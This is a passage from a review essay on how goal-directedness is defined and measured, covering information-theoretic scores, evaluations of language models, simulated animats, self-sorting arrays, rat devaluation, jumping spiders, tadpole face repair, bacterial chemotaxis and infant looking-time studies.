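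$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}} .$$

The number $\beta$ expresses competence. At $\beta = 0$ all choices are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows, the system chooses the best option more and more reliably. For one choice among $n$ options, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \log_2 \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n} \right] ,$$

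where the average is over what the system really observes and does.

Suppose a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, there is no ice, and a mouse that can smell the cheese goes towards it 80% of the time. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is $1/(1 + e^{-2\beta})$. The best prediction is 0.8, when $\beta = \ln 2$, and the score is

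$$0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2 + 1 \approx 0.28 \text{ bits.}$$

(MacDermott et al. use natural logarithms, which give 0.19.) A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 1 bit, and one that wanders at random scores 0.

In this example, the mouse with the highest score has a one-to-one mapping from the cheese's location to the direction it moves, and a many-to-one mapping from the cheese's location to the outcome, since it gets the cheese on either side. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese has the same kinds of mappings and also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because avoiding the cheese every time is as unlikely to be an accident as finding it every time. They note that anyone who dislikes this result could give a negative score to systems that do worse than random.

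Choosing the best $\beta$ for each goal also means that doubling the value of the cheese in the model doesn't change how goal-directed the mouse seems. With a fixed $\beta$, the mouse would seem more goal-directed even though its behaviour was the same.

The score measures evidence, so it falls when success is easy. In a small simulation, MacDermott and colleagues placed a target next to a cliff and then widened it from one square to several. The best behaviour scored lower for the wider target, because more behaviours would have reached it. They also had a neural network search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour. The score for that goal stayed high, because the best behaviour headed for the nearest target squares, and a goal that valued only those squares predicted it more precisely. An observer could therefore find stronger evidence for a narrow goal than for the one the simulation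 rewarded.

A theorem in the same work states that if the mouse's movements can affect the cheese only through the mouse's location, the mouse's score for goals about location is at least as high as its score for goals about cheese. The score alone therefore cannot show that the mouse values the location only as a means to the cheese. Changing what the location leads to, as Kenton and colleagues do, might show this.

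### No cheese, a black hole and different kinds of cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard alter the mouse example to produce counterexamples to the definition. In one version there is no cheese, so wandering at random does as well as any other behaviour. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, because it makes any system goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. But the score is 0 in this case, as it is for their "cheese-craving" stone, which cannot move. They acknowledge this and reply that 0 is also the highest score available in such cases, so every behaviour is equally goal-directed.

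Still, a score of 0 is a poor answer if it means that the mouse has no goal. Scheffler's cat also seems to have a goal while it crouches in front of an empty hole. For MacDermott and colleagues, a low score means only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal, and the system may still have one.

In another version, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mapping from its movements to its final location is many-to-one, so the movements are no evidence that it wanted to end up there, and the score is again 0. The score therefore excludes cases like the stone on the slope, where the end is the same whatever the system does. Samengo's criterion counts the mouse as goal-directed, because mice from many starting squares all finish in one place. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the score depends on what the observer's model contains. For instance, if the model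 also records when the mouse reaches the hole, a mouse that goes straight in could score above 0 for arriving early.

The hardest question for these methods is how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, only the protein in it, or relief from hunger. It might want the cheese now or be content to claim it for later. If every trial uses cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" predict the same movements and get the same score.

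An experimenter can distinguish between particular pairs of goals. Suppose half the trials use brie instead of cheddar, and the mouse approaches each cheese 80% of the time. "Get cheese" still scores 0.28 bits, but "get cheddar" predicts nothing in the brie trials, so its average is only 0.14. The mouse might still want only cheese made from cow's milk, or only cheese in this particular grid. Each distinction needs another trial, so no finite set of trials rules out every more detailed goal.

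Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the grid, each able to see what the other does. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's actions then depend on the other's, and a simple causal diagram doesn't allow such loops. Methods from game theory can handle them, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

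### Ability and willingness

A mouse that approaches the cheese only 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, whether its nose is unreliable or it doesn't much care about the cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) argues that performance on a task often reflects ability more than goal-directedness, which it defines as a system's willingness to use its abilities in pursuit of a goal.

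Their method first tests a language model's separate abilities in controlled settings. From these results, they work out how well the model could do on a larger task that combines the abilities, and compare this with how well it does. One simple way to express such a comparison is

$$\frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{achievable} - \text{random}} .$$

A mouse that can tell where the cheese is only 80% of the time can score at most 0.8. If it does score 0.8, its ratio is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(0.8 - 0.5) = 1$. A mouse that can always tell where the cheese is but also scores 0.8 has a ratio of $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense.

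The correction also answers part of the objection about missing cheese. If nothing the mouse could do would help, the achievable result equals the random one, so the ratio is undefined instead of 0. But measuring ability raises the original problem again, because an ability test works only if the system tries to pass it. A mouse that doesn't try during the smell test will appear to have a poor sense of smell, and its later indifference to the cheese will look like full effort.

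*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also first tests capability and then changes the environment. Changes that kept the task equally difficult made little difference to the language-model agent it studied, but irrelevant objects that resembled goals affected the agent's behaviour. An observer who looked only at how often the agent completed the task could easily miss this effect.

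### Looking for goals inside

If different goals can fit the same behaviour, the system's internal states might distinguish them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, train a classifier to do this. They first define the goal-directedness of a behaviour $\pi$ by comparing two ways it might have arisen,

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{someone picked a goal, then a near-optimal behaviour for it})}{P(\pi \mid \text{someone picked a behaviour at random})} .$$

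If the two origins are initially equally likely and a classifier gives the first a probability of 0.8, then $G = 0.8/0.2 = 4$. In small simulated environments, the most useful clue was whether the system stayed where it was. Systems that did so less often tended to look more goal-directed. That makes sense for goals picked at random, but a system whose goal was to stay put would look aimless.

For language models, Xu and Rivera needed a substitute, since nobody can pick at random from all of a model's possible behaviours. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 2 on maths problems. Some copies received feedback on one random word or word fragment in each text, and others on every word or fragment. Xu and Rivera treat the sparser feedback as more like having a distant goal. A classifier that saw only the models' internal activity learned to tell the two groups apart. On models trained with a different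 set of problems, it also ranked copies that received feedback on ten fragments between the two groups.

Xu and Rivera call the results preliminary. The classifier clearly detected something about how the models were trained, but nobody knew independently which copies had goals, or whether any did. It may have learned to recognise only the effects of sparse feedback.

Rajcic and Søgaard tried a similar approach and failed. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks and gave the networks' connection strengths to another classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task. They attribute this to the many ways in which a network can carry out the same task. For example, eight interchangeable units in a network's middle layer have $8! = 40{,}320$ possible orders, which all give the same input-output mapping but different lists of connection strengths.

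That explanation is plausible, but the failure doesn't show that there was nothing to find. A different classifier or more networks might have succeeded, and Xu and Rivera's classifier used the networks' activity instead of their connections. It's also unclear whether a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal.

Finding information about a goal inside a system isn't enough to show that the system has that goal either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* tests whether goal-relevant information can be recovered from an agent's internal activity before and after it reasons. But a mouse's nose contains information about the cheese even if the mouse isn't hungry. To show that this information guides behaviour, an experimenter would have to change the information and see whether the mouse went somewhere else.

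### Mappings that change themselves

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* looks at how a system transforms its inputs instead of which goal it pursues. In what it calls a Class I system, anybody who knows the rule can recover the input from the output, apart from some noise. A Class II system changes the input irreversibly but always by the same rule. In a Class III system, the rule also changes in response to the system's own outputs. If $I_t$ is the input at time $t$, $R_t$ the output, $T_t$ the current rule and $\varepsilon_t$ the noise, then

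$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t , \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t) ,$$

where $G$ determines how the rule changes. The proposal is that only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III isn't enough to make something an agent.

This would make a many-to-one mapping from inputs to outputs necessary for agency. However, the thermostat doesn't fit neatly. The hierarchy puts the classical on/off thermostat in Class I, but you can't tell from "on" whether the room is at 15°C or 10°C. It also puts a "bang-bang" thermostat, which is another name for an on/off one, in Class II. In the simulation that illustrates Class I, the input remains recoverable because a timer controls the switching and the input doesn't affect it.

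A system can also change its own rule without losing any information. For example, a code could move the first letter of a word forward by one place and each later letter forward by the alphabet position of the last letter it produced. CAT becomes DEY, since C moves one place to D, A moves four places to E, and T moves five places to Y. The rule depends on past outputs, as the equations require, but CAT can still be recovered from DEY. The equations therefore don't guarantee the irreversible change that the hierarchy also requires, and it isn't obvious why an agent would need both.

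The boundary between the upper two classes depends on the description as well. The hierarchy's example of Class II is a memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. Its response changes over time, but its rule counts as fixed in the hierarchy because the equations behind the change are fixed. The equations are also fixed in the Class III example, a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. If an observer treats that sensitivity as part of the component's state, the rule is fixed and the component moves down to Class II. This is awkward for an account that rejects observer-relative agency so that agency can be an objective feature of a system.

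### What the results take for granted

These methods give different results even for a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues find the device and agent descriptions of it about equally good. It gets the full 1 bit of maximum entropy goal-directedness, like the perfect mouse, if the room is equally likely to be too cold or too warm and the thermostat always responds correctly. Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only if its designers are part of the system. The theorem of McGregor and colleagues implies that some goal and set of beliefs uniquely determine its behaviour, but the theorem also applies to the stone that never moves.

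The verdicts differ because each method starts from its own definition. Besides a boundary, inputs and actions, the scores require the observer to choose goals or variables, and Kenton and colleagues' method requires experiments that change the consequences of actions. But the verdict also depends on the system's behaviour. An observer who uses the same grid, lists and priors as Orseau and colleagues cannot conclude that the circling triangle is probably heading for a balloon.

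## Experiments on simulated, animal and cellular systems

A record of behaviour is consistent with many goals, partly because it covers only the situations that happened to arise. Experimenters can create new situations by moving the starting point, blocking a route or changing the value of an outcome. In a simulation, they can also inspect every part of the system, so they don't have to guess at the mechanism.

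### Two brains with the same score

*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes simulated creatures, called animats, that evolved to catch falling blocks. An animat moves left or right along the bottom of a grid while blocks fall one at a time, drifting sideways. It scores well by catching blocks one square wide and avoiding blocks three squares wide. Its brain has at most two sensors, two motors and four internal elements, each either on or off.

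Fifty populations of animats started with no connections in their brains and evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen populations produced animats with perfect scores, and in six of those, the brain contained feedback connections.

Albantakis compares two of the perfect brains. In one, signals travel only forwards, from the sensors through the middle elements to the motors. In the other, the two middle elements also affect each other. The description "it tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" fits both animats equally well.

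Albantakis distinguishes the two brains using *integrated information*, written $\Phi$, a quantity from a theory of consciousness. Roughly, $\Phi$ is the least information a system can lose when divided into parts. It is zero for any brain whose signals travel only forwards, because at least one part is unaffected by the rest. The two middle elements of the other brain have a positive $\Phi$, so she considers them a single entity with its own boundary, which excludes the sensors and motors.

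People who watch the animats see creatures with intentions, but Albantakis concludes that this is due to the observers, not the animats. She doesn't attribute goals to the animat with the integrated brain either, since she thinks a system needs far more mechanisms to have goals of its own. Her comparison shows that animats with different causal structures can achieve a perfect score. The theory, which many neuroscientists dispute, assumes that this structure matters for goals. On Millikan's view, both animats would have the same goal, because both descend from animats that reproduced by catching small blocks, under a rule that Albantakis chose.

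As with the mouse that only ever met cheddar, the scores don't show exactly what the goal is, because no block was two squares wide. In a harder task, where animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they evolved more integrated brains. But Albantakis accepts that a brain without feedback could do any such task if it had enough elements, so success at a hard task doesn't prove that a brain is integrated.

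### Arrays that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, study an even simpler system, a row of numbers that puts itself in order. Each number, or "cell", follows its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, a cell swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, and with its right neighbour if it is larger. Some cells are "frozen" and never start a swap. Other cells can move a *movable* frozen cell but not an *immovable* one.

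Zhang and colleagues define *sortedness* as the percentage of cells that are in the right order relative to the cell on their left. If sortedness falls and then rises by more than it fell, they call this *delayed gratification* and measure it as

$$D = \frac{\text{rise} - \text{fall}}{\text{fall}} .$$

For example, a fall of 4 percentage points followed by a rise of 5 gives 0.25. In bubble sort, the average over 100 runs was 0.24 with no frozen cells, 0.29 with one, 0.32 with two and 0.37 with three. In insertion sort, where cells swap only with the neighbour on their left, the average rose from 1.10 to 1.19. Selection sort, which allows swaps over longer distances, showed no clear trend. Since the arrays in the first two methods backtracked more when there were more obstacles, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backtracking isn't random, and that the arrays can temporarily move away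 from their goal to get round a defect.

The swapping rule explains why sortedness falls, even with no frozen cells. The table follows four numbers through one possible bubble sort.

| Step | Array | Neighbouring pairs in order | Pairs out of order anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 4 1 2 | 2 of 3 | 4 |
| Swap 4 and 1 | 3 1 4 2 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Swap 3 and 1 | 1 3 4 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 |
| Swap 4 and 2 | 1 3 2 4 | 2 of 3 | 1 |
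| Swap 3 and 2 | 1 2 3 4 | 3 of 3 | 0 |

The first swap corrects one neighbouring pair but breaks up two others that were in order, so sortedness falls. The last column counts every pair in the wrong order, whether or not the two numbers are next to each other. Each swap of neighbours in the wrong order removes exactly one such pair, with or without frozen cells. By this measure, the array never moves away from its goal, and bubble sort and insertion sort would show no delayed gratification.

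The cells in a bubble sort also cannot get round an immovable frozen cell, because they swap only with their neighbours. The numbers on each side of it sort themselves separately, which usually leaves a break in the order on both sides. If there are $m$ cells on its left, the chance that the largest of them exceeds the frozen number is $m/(m+1)$, and the same reasoning applies on the right. For a frozen cell at a random place in a row of 100, the expected number of breaks is therefore

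$$2\left(1 - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100}\frac{1}{n}\right) \approx 1.90 .$$

Zhang and colleagues found an average of 1.91. This is what one would expect if nothing gets past the obstacle.

The increase in $D$ from 0.24 to 0.37 shows that frozen cells affect the backtracking. But a cell that never starts a swap changes the order of the other swaps, and this could change $D$ without any cell detecting an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that the cells never check whether their moves have worked. They reply that the behaviour of living things must also be consistent with physics, and that people may still need other concepts to predict it. This is a fair defence of the claim that the array tends towards numerical order, as when bubble sort with one movable frozen cell averaged no errors over 100 runs. It is a weaker defence of attributing delayed gratification, because that depends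 on the choice of measure.

When Zhang and colleagues mixed cells that followed different rules in the same array, cells with the same rule temporarily gathered together, although nobody had programmed them to. The proportion of neighbours with matching rules started at 0.5 and peaked at 0.72 for a mixture of bubble and selection cells, compared with 0.65 in a control where the two groups were labelled differently but followed the same rule. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cells gather because selection cells sort faster and so reach their places first. This is a simpler explanation than saying that the cells wanted to be with their own kind, as an observer might. Bubble and insertion cells, which are about equally fast, differed least from their control, with a peak of 0.65 compared with 0.61.

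### Rats and unwanted food

Experimenters can't read a rat's rules as they can a sorting program's, but they can change how much the rat values an outcome. In *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, and gave them a second kind whatever they did. The psychologists then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods, which gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and others an aversion to the free food. Finally, all the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

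The test had to take place without food. If pressing had still produced the unpleasant food, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing had a bad result. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought this food and that this food was now unpleasant. The second food served as a control. Both groups had been ill and had eaten both foods, so illness alone cannot explain why one group pressed less.

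Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation* and use it to distinguish goal-directed actions from *habits*, which a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's value.

| | Rat likes the food | Rat dislikes the food |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: press to get the food | Presses | Stops |
| Habit: press when the lever is there | Presses | Presses |

Only the first column occurs during training, so an observer who records the mapping from lever to pressing will find the same mapping for both kinds of rat, however many trials there are. The difference appears only in a larger mapping whose inputs are both the lever and the value of the food. None of the methods that score behaviour could detect it from the training record alone.

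In a follow-up published in 1982, Adams found that more training could make rats keep pressing for food they no longer wanted. Rats that had earned 100 rewards stopped readily, as a goal-directed animal would, but rats that had earned 500 continued. An observer who took their steady pressing as a sign of a strong goal would have been wrong. Later experiments have not always found this effect. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to induce habits in people.

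Adams and Dickinson's result might have another explanation: the lever became attractive through its association with the food, and the rats approached it less once the food lost its appeal. In 1996, Dickinson and colleagues tested this with a pole that rats pushed one way for one food and the other way for another. When they made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less in the direction that earned it, even though both directions used the same pole.

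A devaluation experiment tests only the outcome that the experimenter chose. A rat that keeps pressing the lever after devaluation might be pursuing something else, such as the lever's click. "Goal-directed" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. The philosopher Samir Okasha separates the debate over whether animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour from the older debate about apparent goals throughout the living world. A kidney may regulate water in the blood, but it has no learned expectation of an outcome, so the devaluation test can't be applied to it.

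### Spiders that lose sight of their prey

A detour experiment changes the route to an outcome without changing the outcome's value. In *Araneophagic Jumping Spiders Discriminate Between Detour Routes That Do and Do Not Lead to Prey* (1997), Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson tested *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. From its starting place, the spider could see its prey and two routes, only one of which led to the prey. To reach either route, it first had to climb down to where it could no longer see the prey. The spiders chose the correct route more often than expected by chance, even when they first had to move away from the prey.

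Like James's frog, the spiders passed a test that a marble would fail. They also chose before trying either route, so they didn't succeed by trial and error. But later work by Tarsitano and Richard Andrew on where the spiders looked suggests a fairly simple rule. A spider's gaze follows a route and turns back when it meets a gap, so the spider spends more time looking at the complete route and then heads for it. Such a rule wouldn't require the spider to imagine catching its prey. Whether the rule replaces the goal or explains how the spider pursues it depends on whether having a goal requires representing the outcome.

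In a maze that contains food, a slime mould, which has no eyes or nervous system, first spreads along every path and then withdraws from all but the shortest. If that path is cut, it soon finds the next best one. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) describes this behaviour from three perspectives. A control theorist sees feedback, a developmental biologist sees goal-directed behaviour, and a cognitive scientist might deny that it involves any agency. These descriptions can lead to different predictions. For example, Hallgren expects the cognitive scientist to make the testable prediction that solving one maze won't help the slime mould with another.

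### Tadpole faces

Groups of cells can also reach a similar end from unusual starting points. Vandenberg, Adams and Levin (2012), in *Normalized Shape and Location of Perturbed Craniofacial Structures in the Xenopus Tadpole*, gave tadpoles of the African clawed frog a wide range of facial defects by interfering with a protein that moves hydrogen ions across cell membranes. Some of these defects became less severe before the tadpoles began to turn into frogs. According to *Bioelectric networks*, the organs move along new paths and over different distances, "as needed", to produce a normal face.

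Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles*, caused defects in four other ways. Three used drugs or chemicals, which the researchers removed once the embryos had developed further. They then scored the facial cartilage at several stages.

| Treatment | Severe cartilage defects at stage 45 | Severe cartilage defects at stage 49 |
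|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | Over 60% | 13% |
| Ethanol | 24% | 12% |
| ICI 118,551 | 90–98% | 90–98% |

The fourth treatment blocked a gene involved in making cartilage. About 80% of those tadpoles had malformed cartilage at first, and 43% did later. After thioridazine, the angle between the nostrils and the midline of the face differed from normal by more than 10° at first and by less than 3° later. The tadpoles given ICI 118,551 often lacked pieces of cartilage and did not grow new ones, so a face cannot recover from every starting point.

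Once the drug had gone, each part of a tadpole's face might simply have continued to develop towards its usual shape, without anything detecting that the face was wrong. The mapping from early to later faces would then be many-to-one for much the same reason as the marble's. Pinet and colleagues measured shapes and angles instead of sizes, so an increase in size alone can't explain their results. Ordinary development towards a common shape still could, and the faces of untreated tadpoles also became more alike with age.

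Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, found that growth doesn't correct every defect. After treatment with the drug ivermectin, defects persisted or got worse, and eyes that had been normal at stage 45 were abnormal by stage 49. Most of the defects caused by thioridazine improved over the same period. However, ivermectin may have disrupted growth itself, so the comparison doesn't show that the recovering tadpoles detected an error. Jones and colleagues counted a feature as corrected when it no longer differed significantly from the same feature in untreated tadpoles, but a remaining difference can fail to be significant because a group is small or variable.

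Interfering with the mechanism provides more direct evidence. Pinet and colleagues gave some of the tadpoles pergolide, a drug that increases dopamine signalling. Tadpoles with defects from thioridazine then failed to correct the angle of their nostrils, though they still corrected the shape of their eyes. Pergolide also shifted the nostrils of tadpoles that had started out normal. The same process may keep normal nostrils in place and move abnormal ones back, as a thermostat both maintains and restores a room's temperature. But the drug might instead push every tadpole's nostrils in the same direction.

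A better test would change the target and leave the current anatomy alone. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) describes something like this in flatworms, which can regrow lost heads. A stable electrical pattern in the worm's tissues determines how many heads it will grow after an injury. Experimenters can change the pattern so that it no longer matches the worm's current number of heads, but the effect appears only after an injury. This resembles turning a thermostat's dial when the heating is off. Chis-Ciure and Levin regard the pattern as a representation of the correct anatomy. A sceptic could call it just one cause of later growth, but would still have to accept that a single setting inside the worm helps determine where that growth stops.

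In the tadpole experiments, researchers chose the average untreated face as their standard and selected which features to compare before they measured any correction. The choice of features could affect whether they judged a face to be corrected. For example, after the treatment that blocked the cartilage gene, the left eye recovered its normal shape but remained too small.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

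Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn two of the behavioural criteria into numbers. Suppose an organism makes $N$ moves, of which $G$ take it towards the goal, and a random move from the same place would do so with probability $R$. Its persistence is

$$P = \frac{G/N - R}{1 - R} ,$$

which is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is towards the goal. They define plasticity as $Q = 1/S$, where $S$ is the average increase in the length of the path for each extra unit of starting distance. An organism that always goes straight to the goal has $S = 1$ and therefore $Q = 1$.

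They first applied these measures to *E. coli* bacteria in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical increased towards one end. Persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel. Since $R$ was 0.5, this means about 52% of the moves were in the right direction. They then asked a person to find a heat source hidden under a metal plate by moving one finger along a grid. Over 40 searches, the person's persistence was between 0.08 and 0.47 at distances of up to about twelve grid units, and plasticity was 0.176.

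The bacteria had a plasticity of either 0.714 or 0.502, depending on which arbitrary line across the channel Lee and McShea counted as the goal. Both figures are well above the person's, but Lee and McShea attach little importance to this because the two tasks were so different. They conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse, but the difference between the tasks weakens this conclusion too.

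Part of the person's persistence did not depend on feeling heat. On average, the person could feel the source from only about four grid units away, but moved towards it more often than expected by chance from further off. The person tended to avoid the edges of the plate and search new areas, which also led towards the source. The bacteria cannot use the chemical as food, so an observer could say that their goal was either the chemical itself or the food that similar chemicals usually indicate.

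Measured persistence also depends on how often the experimenter records the organism's position. Lee and McShea recorded the bacteria every half-second. A simpler, hypothetical organism might take equal steps, each with an independent 52% chance of being towards the goal. If every step were recorded, its persistence would be 0.04. But after 101 steps, it would be closer to a distant goal than it was at the start about 66% of the time, so recording only every 101st position would give a persistence of about 0.31.

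To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea counted only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them. They see no reason why this would bias the result. However, a bacterium that starts far away and wanders is the least likely to arrive in time. Leaving out these long paths would make distance seem to matter less, and so make the bacteria seem more plastic.

A marble that sinks through honey to the bottom of a bowl would get the highest possible score on both measures, because it never moves away from the bottom and never takes a longer path than necessary. This isn't an objection to how Lee and McShea use the measures, since they say explicitly that persistence and plasticity cannot determine whether a system is goal-directed, and apply them only to systems that people already agree have goals.

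### Comparison with a random search

Chis-Ciure and Levin compare a system with a random search for the same outcome. Their measure of search efficiency is

$$K = \log_{10}\frac{\text{cost of a random search}}{\text{cost of the system's search}} ,$$

so each additional point means that the system is ten times more efficient. They apply it to amoeba-like cells that move towards a chemical and to flatworms that regrow their heads after exposure to barium. Their estimates range from about 200 times as efficient as chance, which gives $K \approx 2.3$, to a sextillion times, which gives $K = 21$. They describe these as conservative.

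But a large advantage over chance isn't enough to show that something has a goal. Suppose a stone rolls down a slope in 1,000 equal steps. A random walker that starts at the top, always steps down from there, and is equally likely to step up or down elsewhere needs an average of $1{,}000^2$, or one million, steps to reach the bottom. If every step counts equally, the stone has $K = 3$, which is higher than the lower of the two biological estimates.

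The score also depends on how the observer describes the search. Finding one particular on-off combination of 70 genes by random search would take about $2^{70} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{21}$ attempts on average. If the observer requires exact settings for ten more genes, that number increases by a factor of about a thousand and $K$ rises by three, even though the organism does nothing different. If the extra genes can have any setting, the number of acceptable combinations also increases by a factor of about a thousand, and $K$ stays the same. The observer therefore has to know which differences matter to the outcome before calculating the score.

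Others object to the broader research programme on intelligence in cells and tissues. Chis-Ciure and Levin discuss the philosopher Fred Adams, who argues that it stretches words such as "learning" and "decision" too far. They also discuss a review by Loy and colleagues (2021), which found that experiments on learning in single-celled organisms have clear limitations and that other researchers could not always replicate them. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that observers define the problem a system is solving, and that different observers can usefully interpret the same events in different ways. They think such interpretations should be judged by whether they lead to new discoveries. For the flatworms, that might mean predicting how they will respond to an untested poison.

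## Experiments on how people and infants attribute goals

Researchers who measure goal-directedness usually choose a goal for the system first, as Lee and McShea did with their bacteria. In everyday life, people usually attribute goals without deliberating, as when they see that a dog is trying to reach a ball. To find out what prompts these attributions, psychologists have shown moving shapes to adults and babies and varied how the shapes move.

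### An aggressive triangle

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, made a stop-motion film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 students and asked them to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she ended up calling the large triangle "he". The other 33 wrote about living beings, mostly people but in two cases birds. All 33 reported that the triangles fought, that the large one later tried to get out of the house, and that it chased the other two.

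There was less agreement about why the shapes did these things. Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 students to treat the shapes as people. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman, and eleven blamed the large triangle's aggressive personality. One thought the large triangle was a mother angry with her two children for coming home late. Some of the agreement may have come from the questions, one of which was "Why did the two triangles fight?" But the first group reported a fight without being asked about one.

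A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more than those of viewers who saw it forwards. In one, the large triangle is a prisoner whom the disc has come to kill, and in another, two parents argue over their child.

Part of the explanation is that viewers have to decide which shape a movement comes from. When a triangle and the door move together, everyone sees the triangle pushing or pulling the door, because the door never moves alone. Heider and Simmel expected that if the door had moved alone elsewhere in the film and the triangle never had, people would have seen the door push the triangle. What viewers already believe about the shapes also matters. A dog running behind a rabbit seems to be chasing it, but a small rabbit running behind a big one seems to be following it. In the reversed film, the two smaller shapes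 move behind the large triangle. Some viewers who considered the triangle timid or guilty said the smaller shapes were chasing it, while other viewers thought it was a businessman leading two customers round a house.

These results come from one film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* notes that many researchers were still using it 75 years later and introduces 32 new animations to test whether other shapes and plots prompt similar descriptions.

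In 1958 Heider pointed to a further cue, *equifinality* (another name for plasticity). Adults who respond to it may only be applying what they have learned about people, so psychologists have also tested infants, who have had much less time to learn.

### Measuring what a baby expects

In a typical experiment, a baby sits on a parent's lap in front of a screen. *The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes the procedure. A computer repeats an animation until the baby looks away for two seconds, which ends the trial. The trials get shorter as the baby loses interest, a process called *habituation*. Once the average length of the last three trials is less than half that of the first three, the experimenter shows the baby two or more new events and compares how long the baby looks at each. The parents in this study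 closed their eyes during these tests so that they couldn't influence the baby.

Researchers interpret longer looking as a sign that the baby did not expect the event. Bremner describes a similar assumption behind experiments on how infants understand physical objects. This assumption may be wrong in a particular case, because babies can also look longer at an event that is new to them, or one that is familiar. In a good experiment, novelty and surprise must therefore predict different results.

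### Jumping over nothing

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, habituated babies to a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. They then removed the barrier and showed the small circle either jumping as before or going straight to the large circle. The straight path was new, so a baby who only noticed movements should have looked longer at it, but the babies looked longer at the familiar jump.

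Csibra reports the same result for nine-month-olds in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (2003). He also describes a control experiment in which the barrier stood behind the small circle instead of in front of it, so from the start the circle jumped even though nothing was in its way. Babies who had seen this looked at the two tests for about the same length of time. A general preference for watching jumps therefore can't explain the original result.

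Csibra's explanation is that infants connect an action, its end state and the physical surroundings by assuming that the action is an efficient way to reach that end state. An infant who knows two of these three can work out the third. In the barrier experiment, the infants knew the goal and the new surroundings, and expected a new action.

Experimenters used a chase to test whether infants can also infer a goal they never see reached. A big ball follows a small one, which escapes through a gap too narrow for the big ball. The big ball goes round and continues in the same direction, and both leave the screen. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the big ball still took the long way round. Another group saw what happened beyond the edge of the screen, where the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer if the big ball went past the small one than if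 it stopped beside it. Scheffler's cat was a problem for definitions that require a goal to be reached, but infants seem to infer the goal without seeing the capture.

Wagner and Carey (2005) replicated and extended the chase result in *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*. They also describe evidence for the remaining inference, in which infants see an action and its end state and infer a barrier they can't see.

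### A goal without a mind

Gergely and colleagues first concluded that 12-month-olds take Dennett's intentional stance. Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that the infants attributed a goal to the circle, but saw no evidence of them attributing beliefs or rationality. Something that turns left to follow a target can do so automatically when it perceives the change, without believing anything about turning left.

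They also objected to making efficiency a condition for having a goal, since this would rule out anything that pursues a goal irrationally. The circle might jump higher than necessary or do two somersaults on the way over, and a man might walk to his destination backwards or while cleaning his glasses. An adult would still attribute a goal to the man, but no theory at the time predicted whether an infant would.

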